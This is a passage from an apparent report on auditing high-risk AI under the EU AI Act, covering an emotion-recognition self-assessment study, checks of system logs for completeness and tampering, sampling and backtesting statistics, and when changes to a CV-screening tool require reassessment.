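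The researchers used an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. It works like a long questionnaire and covers six areas: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. They assessed only reliability and fairness because they lacked time.

The rebuilt model chose among anger, fear, calm and surprise, and was right in 53.88% of cases. Further tests showed that its average confidence was only about 27%, compared with 25% for an even guess among the four emotions. This low confidence was not apparent from the documented accuracy. Information on the age, sex and ethnicity of the people in the images was also missing, so nobody could have checked the model for bias.

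The researchers built a larger network and added a third collection of images. They labelled the faces by demographic group with help from another program, and altered copies of the images to imitate poor lighting and head coverings. Accuracy on the new test data was 68.19%, and average confidence rose to 78.7%. The accuracy figures come from different data sets, so the 14-point difference doesn't measure the improvement exactly. The higher confidence isn't necessarily better, because if 78.7% is the average over all answers, the new model is about ten points more confident than it is accurate.

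| Group | Accuracy of the improved model |
|---|---|
| Women | 69.78% |
| Men | 66.22% |
| White | Nearly 70% |
| Asian | 67% |
| African American | 62% |
| Aged 70 and over | 45.61% |

Autischer and colleagues concluded that the system satisfied the catalogue because its overall accuracy passed their 60% threshold and they judged the gaps between groups acceptable. Accuracy for people over 70 was well below 60%, but the researchers couldn't find more images of that age group and pointed out that older people weren't the installation's main audience. They added that the gap would have to be closed before the system could be certified for other uses. The people who judged this result acceptable had also built the model. An outside assessor might have accepted their reasoning too, or might have asked for a notice at the entrance.

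The assessment is not presented as establishing legal conformity. The harmonised standards were unfinished, so nothing could create a presumption of conformity. The catalogue is not one of those standards, and completing it is not the procedure the Act requires before a provider signs its declaration. A provider would also need a quality management system, full technical documentation and a plan for monitoring the system after sale. Without harmonised standards or common specifications, a provider of a high-risk emotion recognition system also needs a notified body to assess the system.

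The study still makes a good case for self-assessment as a way to improve a system. The questionnaire led the researchers to run tests they might otherwise have skipped, and they wrote much of the documentation as they went. But the study covered only one system and had no outside assessment for comparison, so it can't show what the researchers overlooked.

### Which checks need an outsider

A provider's own staff can check for completeness, trace requirements and compare versions at least as well as an outsider. They know where the records are, can automate much of the work and can repeat it with every release. Two competent people should reach the same answer because, for example, a test report is either in the file or not. An outsider therefore adds little unless someone is hiding something. Recalculating a result or rerunning the provider's own test is similarly mechanical.

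Independence matters more where the assessor has to make choices. The developers who decided that past invitations were good labels are poorly placed to question that decision. If they also pick the fresh test cases, they may unintentionally favour the kind of applicant they had in mind when they built the tool. Independence also matters in deciding whether an error rate is acceptable, as the emotion-recognition study shows.

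The independent person doesn't always have to come from another company. A provider could do as banks do and give the job to employees outside the development team who have the power to stop a release. They would probably catch many of the same faults as an outsider, but according to Verma and colleagues, outsiders tend not to regard internal audits as credible, partly because companies rarely share the results. A start-up of five people may have nobody suitable, and would then have to pay an outsider even for a second opinion meant only for internal use.

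### Simplified files for smaller companies

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council extended the simplified form for small companies to small mid-caps, which face similar administrative burdens. Otherwise, a growing company would come under the rules for large companies all at once. Providers that use the form must still supply every element of Annex IV. AESIA similarly says in its non-binding guide, which predates the amendment, that smaller companies may submit equivalent documentation if it meets the same objectives and standards of evidence.

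A standard form should make the completeness check easier, since an empty box is obvious, but it also makes the check less informative, because "bias tests: passed" fills a box as well as a proper report does. Tracing suffers most if the form replaces test reports with summaries, because the assessor then can't follow a risk to an actual result. A shorter file should contain fewer contradictions, but the assessor can match it to the released system only if the file gives the exact model, data and software versions.

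For the conceptual review, a line or two on why the provider chose its data and measures won't be enough, and the assessor will have to question the developers. In a company of five, that may work better than reading, because the person who made the choice is probably available to explain it. Reperformance and challenger models depend mainly on access to the data and the system, and the form doesn't reduce a notified body's rights to that access. The assessor still needs the test settings and the definition of a correct answer to tell whether a discrepancy comes from a wrong result or a different test.

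Makers of CV-screening tools will fill in the technical documentation form for their own use and for an authority that may never ask for it. A small company should still keep the full test reports behind its summaries, because it will need them when it retrains the model and because even a company with a dozen employees can sell a tool that ranks a million applicants.

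## Methods for checking system logs

The technical documentation describes how a provider expects its AI system to behave, while the log records what the system did. An assessor can use the log to check, for example, whether a CV-screening tool performs as well on real applicants as it did in tests, but only if the log is complete and unaltered.

### What to log, and who keeps it

Article 12 of the AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its life. The log must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use.

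The Act doesn't list the events that most systems must log, so the maker of the CV tool decides what to record. A useful entry would contain the application number, the time, the software version, the score and what the recruiter then did. The AAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, adds records of training runs and data versions, which let an assessor trace a bad score to the data behind it.

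Remote biometric identification is the only high-risk use with a minimum list of what logs must record. Software that checks stadium visitors against a database of banned fans, for example, must record when each use started and ended, which database it searched, the images that led to a match, and who verified the result. An auditor can use these entries to count how often the software wrongly matched a fan who wasn't banned, but not how often it missed one who was, because the log need not include images that produced no match.

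Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer. Whoever hosts the CV tool, whether the provider or the employer, will usually hold its log. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu and the European Commission's *Article 26*, both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Banks keep them with the records that financial services law already requires.

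Six months is short compared with the ten years for which the provider must keep the technical documentation. To check whether its credit score predicted defaults within a year, a bank needs logs more than a year old. A provider should therefore keep logs for as long as the outcome takes to appear, plus enough time to analyse it.

### The unfinished logging standard

The international standard for AI logs, ISO/IEC 24970, should eventually make these choices less arbitrary. National standards bodies voted on a draft between November 2025 and February 2026, according to the cover of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reports that the standard had reached the final-draft stage by June. A month later, Luxembourg's official data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), still listed it as under development. iTeh Standards'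 catalogue entry, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, gives June 2027 as the publication date for the European version, about six months before the rules for Annex III systems apply.

The draft covers events from routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention, according to the summary in VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025). For errors, the log should show how severe the problem was, whether the system tried again and whether it alerted anyone. The draft doesn't prescribe a fixed format, so an auditor may have to learn a different one for each client.

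A European draft, prEN 18229-1, builds on the international one and, as Smith explains, is the one meant to give providers the presumption of conformity. The contents list of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes a section on continually reassessing which events to log. Reassessment matters because the provider derives many of these events from its own risk analysis. If it never considered career breaks a risk, it probably won't log anything that would reveal one.

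### Before sale and after

A system has only test logs until people start using it. Before it issues a certificate, a notified body can check that the logging works, but it can't check how the system performs for customers.

| Question | Before sale, with test logs | After sale, with logs from real use |
|---|---|---|
| Is the log complete? | Submit 500 test applications and look for 500 entries; cut the connection and see whether the log shows the failure | Match the entries with the employer's own records |
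| Has anyone altered it? | Log in as an administrator and try to change an entry | Recalculate the fingerprints and compare them with an outsider's copies |
| Does the system work as claimed? | Replay the provider's test cases | Replay and sample real cases, and compare predictions with outcomes |

A provider can narrow the gap by testing with real users before sale, which Article 60 of the Act allows under a real-world testing plan. Otherwise, the checks in the right-hand column have to wait for the notified body's surveillance audits. The maker of the CV tool has no such audits, so it will have to do the checks itself.

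In its plan for monitoring a high-risk AI system after sale, the provider must set out how it will check the system's logs. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for these plans, which leaves providers of Annex III systems three months to use them.

### Is the log complete?

An auditor can't tell from a log alone what is missing, so they need a second record of the same events to compare it with, preferably one that the provider doesn't control. TÜV Rheinland never made such a comparison at PIP. The second record could be the employer's personnel database for the CV tool, or the hospital's archive of X-rays for the fracture software.

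Suppose an employer's database contains 10,000 hiring decisions from the past six months, but the CV tool's log has only 9,640 entries. The auditor finds that 210 of the 360 missing decisions were on internal applications, which recruiters assessed without the tool, and that 95 were made during a four-hour outage of the logging service, leaving 55 unexplained.

The 55 missing records cover about half a percent of all decisions and could be harmless if they resemble the rest. If 48 of them concern the same warehouse job, someone may have deleted them, or the tool may crash on a certain type of CV. If it does crash, the applicants it served worst would be missing from its accuracy figures.

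Comparing totals can undercount the decisions that have no log entry. The 9,640 entries might include 120 duplicates from applicants who corrected their CVs and were scored again. Only 9,520 decisions would then have an entry, leaving the auditor 480 to explain. Matching each decision to its entry by application number avoids this error and also finds entries without a decision, such as those for applicants whom the tool scored but the recruiter forgot.

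If the auditor can't recover the missing entries, it can still calculate how much they could change the error rate. Suppose experts judge the tool wrong in 482 of the 9,640 logged cases, or 5%, and the tool also handled the 360 cases missing from the log. If it got all 360 right, the true error rate is 482 out of 10,000, or 4.8%. If it got them all wrong, the rate is 842 out of 10,000, or 8.4%. A provider's claim of an error rate below 10% holds in either case, but a provider that claims 6% has to find the missing entries.

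### Has anyone altered it?

Any administrator with the right password can change an ordinary log file. A provider facing a discrimination claim might be tempted to improve a few scores, and an employer might want to add a record of a human review that never took place.

A timestamp from the computer's own clock is weak evidence of when a log entry was made, since an administrator can set the clock back. A timestamp from an outside service is harder to manipulate. The service receives a digital fingerprint of the entry, adds the time and signs both, which proves that the entry existed by then. Write-once storage lets users add and read entries but not change or delete them until a set date, though it protects false entries as well as true ones.

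In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone changes an entry, its fingerprint and all later ones change. But a provider that controls the whole log can recalculate the chain in seconds. It can also delete the most recent entries, and the shorter chain will look intact.

An external witness closes this loophole. The provider sends the latest fingerprint to an organisation it doesn't control, for example every night. If the provider later rewrites last month's entries, the new chain won't match the fingerprints the witness holds. The provider can still alter entries made since the last deposit, so hourly deposits give better protection than nightly ones.

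The provider could also invent an entry before adding it to the chain. Attested execution is meant to prevent this by running the software in a protected area of the processor, which signs a statement identifying the code that ran there. An auditor can then confirm that an entry came from the approved version of the software and was not written by hand. The code may still have faults, and an attacker who breaks the processor's protection can forge the statement.

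*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) sorts methods for checking system logs into four grades, based on who could alter the evidence without detection.

| Grade | What the auditor relies on | Tampering that an auditor could detect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI system's own account of what it did | None |
| 1 | A log that the provider controls | Changes by the AI system |
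| 2 | Signed entries in a log with an external witness | Also later changes by the operator, the hosting company or the provider |
| 3 | Entries from attested execution | Also entries that the provider invented before they reached the log |

An audit gets the grade of the weakest record its conclusion depends on. If the CV tool's scores come from a witnessed log but the recruiters' decisions come from a spreadsheet, the finding that recruiters reviewed every rejection gets grade 1 at best.

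Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that Article 12 requires automatic logging but not protection against tampering. A grade 1 log could therefore satisfy the article. They suggest grade 2 as a provisional minimum for high-risk systems, though they acknowledge that they haven't calibrated this threshold. Their grades are meant for AI agents that act with little supervision, and they consider a conventional audit sufficient for software that scores applications for a human to decide. But the CV tool's log is no harder to rewrite than an agent's, so the grades are useful for it too. A small company could probably achieve grade 2, which needs signatures and a willing witness, whereas attested execution needs suitable hardware and people who understand it.

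**Coverage.** Evidence with the highest grade can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that monitored 3,413 public web addresses and excluded 82 of them because its program may have read only part of the page. In most of these cases, the program had stopped at its limit of about 8 megabytes. A fingerprint of part of a page is genuine, but someone might mistake it for a fingerprint of the whole page.

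They therefore want every important record to come with a coverage declaration that states whether the recording finished, which population the record comes from, and what was left out and why. For the CV tool, the declaration could state that recording was complete except for a four-hour outage, that the record covers all external applications from January to June, and that internal applications were excluded because the tool didn't score them. The auditor can then check each statement against the employer's database. Without a declaration, an auditor should draw conclusions only about the entries it has seen.

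A US regulation, 21 CFR Part 11, already requires medical device companies to keep an audit trail for some of their electronic records. A computer must automatically record the date and time whenever someone creates, changes or deletes a record that the regulator requires. The new entry must not hide the old one, and the company has to keep the audit trail for as long as the record itself.

The same rule would suit the CV tool. If a recruiter changes "reject" to "invite", the log should keep both decisions, with the recruiter's identity and the time of the change. An auditor could then see whether a manager had revised 40 decisions the evening before the audit. The rule mainly catches people who use the software normally. Catching an administrator who can switch off the audit trail requires a stronger control, such as an external witness.

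### Tracing and replaying single cases

Once the log seems complete and genuine, the auditor can use it to examine how the system behaved. The simplest method is to trace one application from the CV, through the text the software extracted and the score it gave, to the recruiter's decision. The auditor might find that the software read a two-column CV straight across the page and scored the jumbled text.

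Tracing also shows what people did with the output. If a recruiter rejected an applicant two seconds after the tool delivered a low score, the recruiter had no time to read the CV in between. One such case means little, but 300 in a row suggest that human oversight is documented but not practised. Many logs couldn't reveal this. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and software versions miss failures in how people and AI systems work together, such as unclear responsibilities or oversight that nobody exercises.

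In a replay, the auditor feeds logged inputs into the logged version of the system and compares the new scores with the logged ones. If 297 of 300 scores agree, the auditor investigates the other three. Someone may have changed a setting without recording it, or altered the scores in the log. A replay is unlikely to reproduce an invented score, so it also provides some protection against forgery.

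To check a logged score by rerunning the tool, the auditor needs the original CVs, the exact software version and its settings. If the tool relies on another company's language model, the supplier may have withdrawn the version that was in use when the scores were logged. Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so the auditor could run each application 20 times and check whether the logged score falls within the usual range.

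A successful replay shows that the system really produced the logged output, which may still be wrong.

### How many records to check

Experts can't reread 10,000 applications, so the auditor draws a random sample. The sample should come from the employer's list of decisions rather than the log, because a sample drawn from the log can't include cases that are missing from it. The auditor should also select the cases itself.

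Suppose experts reread a sample of rejected applications and count a rejection as an error if they can't justify it from the CV. How many do they have to read without finding an error before the auditor can rule out an error rate of 5% or more?

If the error rate is p, one randomly chosen case is correct with probability 1 − p. For n independent cases, the chance that all are correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants this chance to be no more than 5%, so that a tool with error rate p would rarely pass by luck:

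(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(0.05). Because ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, so the smallest sufficient sample is:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

For an error rate of 5%, this is −2.996 / −0.0513, or 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 cases. For 1% it needs 299, the same number as in the factory inspections that Zanon Diaz and colleagues describe. Dividing 3 by the error rate gives nearly the same answers, 60 and 300, and is easier to remember.

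This rule can fail good systems. A tool with a true error rate of 0.5% is well within the 1% limit, but a sample of 299 cases has about a 78% chance of containing at least one error. The auditor can reduce this risk by allowing one error in a larger sample, of 93 cases for the 5% limit or 473 for the 1% limit, but must choose this option before starting. Extending a sample from 299 to 473 only after finding an error gives the tool a second chance, so more bad tools will pass than the calculation allows for.

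A random sample also contains few people from small groups. If 2% of rejected applicants are over 60, a sample of 299 includes about six of them. An auditor who wants to rule out a 5% error rate for that group must draw 59 of its members separately.

### Backtesting

Supervisors check banks' value-at-risk models with a standard backtest, introduced in 1996 by the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors. A bank's model estimates a loss that the bank should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred (99% coverage). The bank then counts the days on which it lost more than that, called exceptions, over 250 trading days, or about a year. A correct model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average.

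The actual number varies by chance. If each day has the same probability p of an exception and the days are independent, the probability of exactly k exceptions is C(250, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. Adding up these probabilities gives the following results for a correct model and for one that really covers only 98% of days:

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Chance with 99% coverage | Chance with 98% coverage |
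|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 10.8% | 53.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | Under 0.1% | 3.0% |

A correct model leaves the green zone about 11% of the time, while a model that produces exceptions at twice the stated rate stays in it about 44% of the time. This is why a yellow-zone result leads to questions and usually a higher capital requirement, but not to automatic rejection. Ten or more exceptions are so unlikely for a correct model that the supervisor presumes a model with that many is faulty.

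The test works for AI if the provider states an error rate. Suppose the maker of the fracture software claims that it misses no more than 1% of hip fractures. A hospital identifies 250 patients whose hip fractures were confirmed by later scans or operations, and checks the log to see whether the software marked each fracture. If it missed four or fewer, the claim stands for now. Five to nine misses would call for an investigation, and with ten or more, the provider should correct the software or withdraw the claim. The auditor has to recalculate the zones for a different error rate or number of patients.

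More cases make the test much more accurate. With 1,000 confirmed fractures and an alarm at 15 misses, software that misses 1% of fractures triggers a false alarm about 8% of the time. Software that misses 2% goes undetected about 10% of the time, compared with 44% in the smaller test. A single hospital may need years to collect that many cases, but a provider with 50 hospitals as customers could collect them in months if the hospitals share their results.

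The calculation depends on several assumptions, and AI systems can easily violate them.

**Known outcomes.** An auditor can check logged results against what happened only when the outcomes are known. A bank can calculate its losses by the evening. A hospital learns of a missed fracture only if the patient comes back or has another scan, so some misses are never recorded and the log makes the software look better than it is. For the CV tool, most outcomes never become known (see "Where the comparison with medical devices and bank models fails"). The auditor can partly make up for this by asking experts to judge 250 randomly chosen rejections without seeing the tool's scores, but this measures how often the tool agrees with the experts, not how well the applicants would have done the job.

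**Independent cases.** If a badly adjusted X-ray machine causes six misses in one afternoon, the hospital has one problem, not six. Suppose the 250 cases come from 25 machines, ten from each, and results from the same machine have a correlation of 0.1. By a standard formula from survey research, they provide only as much information as 250 / (1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 132, independent cases. The zones then give false alarms more often than the table indicates.

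The test assumes a constant error rate. If the provider installs an update in June, the auditor should count the cases before and after it separately. Otherwise, good results from the old version can conceal poor performance by the new one.

### Trends in complaints

Device manufacturers also watch for problems that users report. Article 88 of the MDR requires them to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of certain incidents that are not serious enough to be reported individually, if the increase could change the balance of benefits and risks. They must set out in advance, in their surveillance plan, how they will recognise such an increase, so that they cannot relax the criteria after seeing the results.

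Suppose the maker of the fracture software expects four complaints a month about false marks and receives ten. If complaints arrive independently at the expected rate, ten or more would occur in only about 0.8% of months, so the company should look for a cause. It should also divide the complaints by the number of X-rays in the log, because if twice as many hospitals use the software, complaints will double even if nothing is wrong with it. A company that repeats this check every month has about a 9% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

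Complaints can reveal problems that the provider didn't think to log, but only if someone notices them. For example, a radiologist sees a false mark on the screen, but the maker of a CV-screening tool will hear mostly from recruiters, who are more likely to complain about a slow program than an unfair one.

### Privacy, and logs that employers hold

Full copies of every CV, kept indefinitely, would make the best log for an auditor, but data protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it once it has served its purpose. datenschutz notizen, a German privacy blog, treats the Act's six months as a baseline for retention schedules. An employer that wants to keep identifiable logs for three years should be able to explain why.

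One solution is to keep the personal data out of the log. Each entry contains an application number, the score, the software version and a fingerprint of the CV, and the CV itself stays in the personnel database. The employer can then delete the CV on time without breaking a hash chain or altering write-once storage. To prevent anyone from testing guesses against the fingerprint, the software should mix a random secret into it and delete the secret along with the CV. Nobody can replay the case once the CV is deleted, so the auditor should do its replays before then.

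Bias tests often need data on ethnicity or health, which an outside auditor may not be allowed to see. Article 4a, which legislators added to the Act in July 2026, lets providers and deployers use such data to detect and correct bias if other data would not be enough. One of the conditions is that no other party may receive or access the data, and the article makes no express exception for auditors. An auditor may therefore have to write the test, let the provider run it and look only at the totals, trusting that the provider ran it properly.

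The provider also can't access many of the logs. If 200 employers have installed the CV tool on their own servers, each holds its own logs. Article 26 requires them to inform the provider of problems where relevant and to cooperate with authorities, but it doesn't require them to give their logs to the provider or its auditor. The employers most willing to share may be those that use the tool most carefully, in which case their logs will give too favourable a picture.

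Employers may also have little to share. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists proof of monitoring and log retention among the evidence deployers lack. It also criticises companies that offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. It says they should be able to name the reviewer and show what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

The provider of a hiring tool can set most of the terms for checking its logs in the sales contract. It could ask every employer to run a small program that counts scores, reversals and errors and sends only the totals, and ask a random selection of employers to let an auditor examine individual cases in confidence. The totals would show which employers have unusual results, and the individual cases would help explain why. Employers have a reason to agree because they need the same figures to know whether the tool is rejecting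 people they would have liked to hire.

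## Keeping an assessment valid when the system changes

An assessor tests one version of a system. If the maker of the CV tool reports 92% accuracy, that figure applies only to the code, settings and trained parameters that were tested. A full assessment of every release would be impractical for a tool that changes every few months, but without any reassessment the CE mark would soon appear on software that nobody has checked. The AI Act requires a new assessment when a system undergoes a "substantial modification".

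### Which changes require a new assessment

A change after sale is a substantial modification if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and it either affects the system's compliance with the core requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. The provider must then repeat the conformity assessment, even if the modified system stays with its current user.

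Article 43(4), in the European Commission's online guide, expressly exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation, but only for systems that continue to learn after sale. The CV tool doesn't learn by itself, so its maker has to rely on the words "foreseen or planned" in the general definition, which aren't limited to learning systems. Those words should cover the change if the technical documentation describes it precisely.

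It's less clear when a change "affects" compliance. Recital 128 refers to changes that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system, and that wording would cover many updates. The EU's Blue Guide on product rules is narrower. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) reduces the Guide's test to a rule of thumb that a change is substantial if it needs extra safeguards because it goes beyond what the first risk assessment covered, introduces a new danger or increases an existing one. By that rule, an update that only makes the tool more accurate isn't substantial. The AI Office was still preparing its own guidelines in June 2026.

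Schnurr describes a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department starts using the tool to decide on promotions, feeds it attendance and performance data, and adds video analysis. Schnurr considers this a likely substantial modification, but leaves milder variants open. On the Act's wording, they would probably come out as follows:

| Change | Probable result |
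|---|---|
| The retailer uses the tool for all its jobs | Substantial if the provider assessed it only for shop jobs |
| The model is retrained on the latest year of applications | Not substantial if the provider planned this and the results for each group stay within its limits |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights in the tool's settings | Not substantial within the range that the provider tested |
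| The vendor replaces the underlying language model | Depends on whether the provider planned it and, if not, on what it does to the results |

The maker of a self-certified tool decides alone whether a change to it is substantial. If the system has a certificate under Annex VII, as the stadium software does, the provider must tell the notified body about any change that could affect the system's compliance or purpose. The notified body then decides whether to require a new assessment or issue a supplement to the certificate. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council applied several points of Annex VII to AI in medical devices, but not the point on changes to a certified system, so the medical device procedure governs those changes.

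A customer that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system, as the retailer would. The original maker must then supply its technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing.

Schnurr explains that, under the Blue Guide, even a new assessment doesn't require a manufacturer to repeat tests or rewrite documentation for aspects that the change doesn't affect. After a change of language model, for example, the CV tool needs new accuracy and bias tests, but the old test of whether the log survives a lost connection may still be valid.

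### Systems already on the market

Systems first sold before the high-risk rules apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. If the CV tool's maker sells its first copy in March 2027, only design changes from 2 December 2027 onwards can end the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The amending regulation doesn't define a "significant" design change. Under its recital, the exemption lasts while the design "remains unchanged" but ends when there is a significant change, so it's unclear whether a small change would also end it. A change plan may not help a system that has never had an initial assessment, because the provider would have had to plan the changes in that assessment.

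The language model's supplier may therefore determine when the exemption ends. If it withdraws the old model in 2028, the CV tool's maker must switch to another, which could well be a significant change. The rule also gives providers a reason to leave a design unchanged when they should improve it.

### How devices and bank models handle change

Suppose the maker of the fracture software wants to retrain it for a new brand of X-ray machine. Under current EU device law, the company first judges whether the change is substantial. If it is, the company informs its notified body before release. The notified body reviews the proposal and decides whether another audit is needed. If it approves the change, it issues a supplement to the certificate. Companies can classify software changes using device guidance that includes examples and a flowchart, although it was written for devices certified under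 the older rules. If the company wrongly treats a change as minor, the notified body may not find out until it checks the change records at a surveillance audit.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve such changes in advance. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer may include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application to sell a device. The plan describes the intended changes, how each will be made and tested, and their benefits and risks. For the fracture software, it could allow retraining for new machines provided the software still misses no more than 1% of hip fractures. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Under the plan, the company can then release a retrained model without a new application only if the model passes the agreed tests and the device keeps its intended use.

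The pending reform of EU device law contains a similar plan, which the manufacturer would agree with its notified body.

Banks sort changes to their capital models by importance. A bank needs its supervisor's permission for material changes, must give notice before using less important ones, and can report the rest afterwards. Some changes, such as a new definition of default, are material whatever their effect on capital. The EU's 2014 rules also made a change material if it cut the risk-weighted assets covered by the model by at least 15%, and required prior notice if the cut was at least 5%. If a change reduced the capital requirement for a €10 billion mortgage portfolio from €200 million to €180 million, the 10% fall would require only prior notice, but the change would be material if it included a new definition of default. The rules also forbade banks from splitting a material change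 into several smaller ones.

| Mechanism | What an outsider reviews | When the change can go live |
|---|---|---|
| EU device notification | Each change that the manufacturer considers substantial | After the notified body approves it |
| FDA change plan | The plan, before the first release under it | Once the new version passes the agreed tests |
| Bank model categories | Material changes closely, others through notices | Depends on the category |
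| AI Act internal control | Nothing, unless an authority asks | When the provider decides |

The FDA's approach would suit AI providers best, because it sets the limits before anyone knows the results. A self-certifying provider can copy the method, but it approves its own plan. Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. A provider could write that it "may replace any component", which would cover every change without any of them being tested. An FDA reviewer could reject such a plan, but under internal control perhaps nobody outside the company will read it.

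### A change plan for the CV tool

The CV tool's supplier announces a new version of its language model. The provider's own code stays the same, but the new model may read the same CV differently. The provider included this plan in its first assessment:

| Part of the plan | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | A newer version of the same supplier's model; the tool's code, instructions to the model, jobs, languages and purpose stay the same |
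| Fixed test set | 2,000 applications judged by experts, half of them suitable, with 500 women and 500 men among the suitable applicants |
| Accuracy limit | At least 91%, or 1,820 correct decisions |
| Limit on group differences | The share of suitable applicants wrongly rejected may differ by at most 4 percentage points between women and men |
| Rollback | The old model stays available for three months. If recruiters reverse more than 5% of low rankings in a week, the provider restores it within one working day and rescores all applications that the new model handled |

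The last part of the rollback rule is easy to forget, but it matters because restoring the old model does not help applicants whom the new one has already rejected. The 5% trigger assumes that recruiters normally reverse about 3% of low rankings. With 1,000 low rankings a week, chance alone would almost never push the reversal rate above 5%. The count of reversals comes from the log (see "Methods for checking system logs").

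The new model could produce any of these results:

| Version | Accuracy | Suitable women rejected | Suitable men rejected | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 92.0% | 8.4% | 7.6% | In use |
| New model, result A | 92.8% | 8.0% | 7.0% | Release under the plan |
| New model, result B | 94.0% | 9.0% | 3.0% | No release without reassessment |
| New model, result C | 89.0% | 11.4% | 10.6% | No release without reassessment |
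| Result A, but the tool now also scores video interviews | 92.8% | 8.0% | 7.0% | Reassessment, because the plan doesn't cover the new function |

Result B has the highest accuracy but fails because the gap between men and women grows to six points. The new model works much better for men than the old one did, but slightly worse for women. Result B would have passed if the plan had set only an accuracy limit.

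If a new version fails the test, the provider doesn't need a new assessment as long as it keeps the current model. To release the failed version anyway, it needs a new assessment and must show that the tool meets the Act's requirements despite the result, which would be hard for result B. If the supplier is about to switch off the current model, the provider may have to find another model or suspend the tool, so its contract with the supplier should include a long overlap between the old and new models.

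The limits must also allow for chance. With 500 suitable applicants in each group and a true rejection rate of 8% in both, the measured gap would exceed four points about 2% of the time. But a tool with a true gap of four points would pass about half the time. A provider that wants to rule out a true gap that large needs a limit below four points and more applicants.

In Result A, the new model makes 16 more correct decisions in total, but it might have corrected 116 old errors and made 100 new ones. If so, the provider should read those 100 applications before release, in case they have something in common.

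### Changes that nobody announces

The plan starts when the supplier announces a change, but the supplier may not announce it. Schnurr finds that the Act largely doesn't specify how companies in the supply chain should notify each other of changes. The written agreement between the provider and its model supplier can fix the model version and set a notice period. Without such terms, a provider that always uses the supplier's latest model could get a new one without warning. A change can be a substantial modification even if the provider doesn't know about it, so the tool's assessment could lapse without anyone noticing.

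The provider can look for silent changes by running the same 100 applications every night. If a new model changes the decision for 5% of applicants, the chance that none of the 100 decisions changes is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If it changes only 0.5% of decisions, the chance of missing it is about 61%, and running the same applications again won't help much. The nightly applications should be separate from the 2,000 in the test set, because the supplier receives every application the provider sends and might use it for training. If the provider runs a downloaded model on its own servers, the supplier can't silently change the model or receive the applications.

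Even an announced and well-tested change to one system can cause problems in another. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery. A second system, from a different company, uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first company recalibrates its system under a plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system now receives risk scores outside the range on which its maker validated it, and may miss patients whose condition is getting worse. Neither company has necessarily made a substantial modification, and the hospital may be the only party that can see the problem.

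### Small changes and worn-out tests

Many small updates can do as much damage as one large one. If a plan allows each version to be half a point less accurate than the last, six updates can take the CV tool from 92% to 89% without breaking the rule. The plan above prevents this because its limits are fixed. But it can't detect drift in anything it doesn't measure, such as the tool gradually being used for warehouse jobs as well as office jobs.

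Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic check on whether small updates have together become a substantial modification, but warns of the extra burden. Schnurr would otherwise keep routine updates outside the regime. Technology companies would welcome that. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the supporters of the series that published the paper, though the author alone is responsible for its views. The periodic check seems worth the extra work, since a provider with a fixed test set can compare the current version with the first one in an afternoon.

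A fixed test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90%, below the plan's minimum of 91%. It has about a 7% chance of reaching 91% on 2,000 applications by luck. If the provider tries ten such models and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. Results on the same applications are partly correlated, so the real chance is probably lower, but developers who study the errors after each attempt can raise it by tuning models to this test without making them better at judging new applicants.

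The provider should record every attempt and confirm the chosen version on applications that the developers have never seen. When it replaces the test set, it should run the old and new models on both sets. Otherwise, it can't tell whether a change in the score comes from the new model or the new applications.

### When is it still the same system?

Ferrario (2026) argues in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* that the definition of substantial modification rests on a judgement about whether the changed system is still the same system. On Ferrario's account, a system stays the same, even if its parts change, as long as it keeps its function, the requirements that define proper functioning (such as accuracy and fairness), and its overall level of performance against them.

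Ferrario applies this to software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains it every night for about a month, adds fairness rules and changes how it explains its decisions. Hospital engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists it's the same system, but many doctors disagree. On Ferrario's account, the new fairness rules and explanations alter what counts as proper functioning, so the doctors are right unless the provider had set out these changes in advance.

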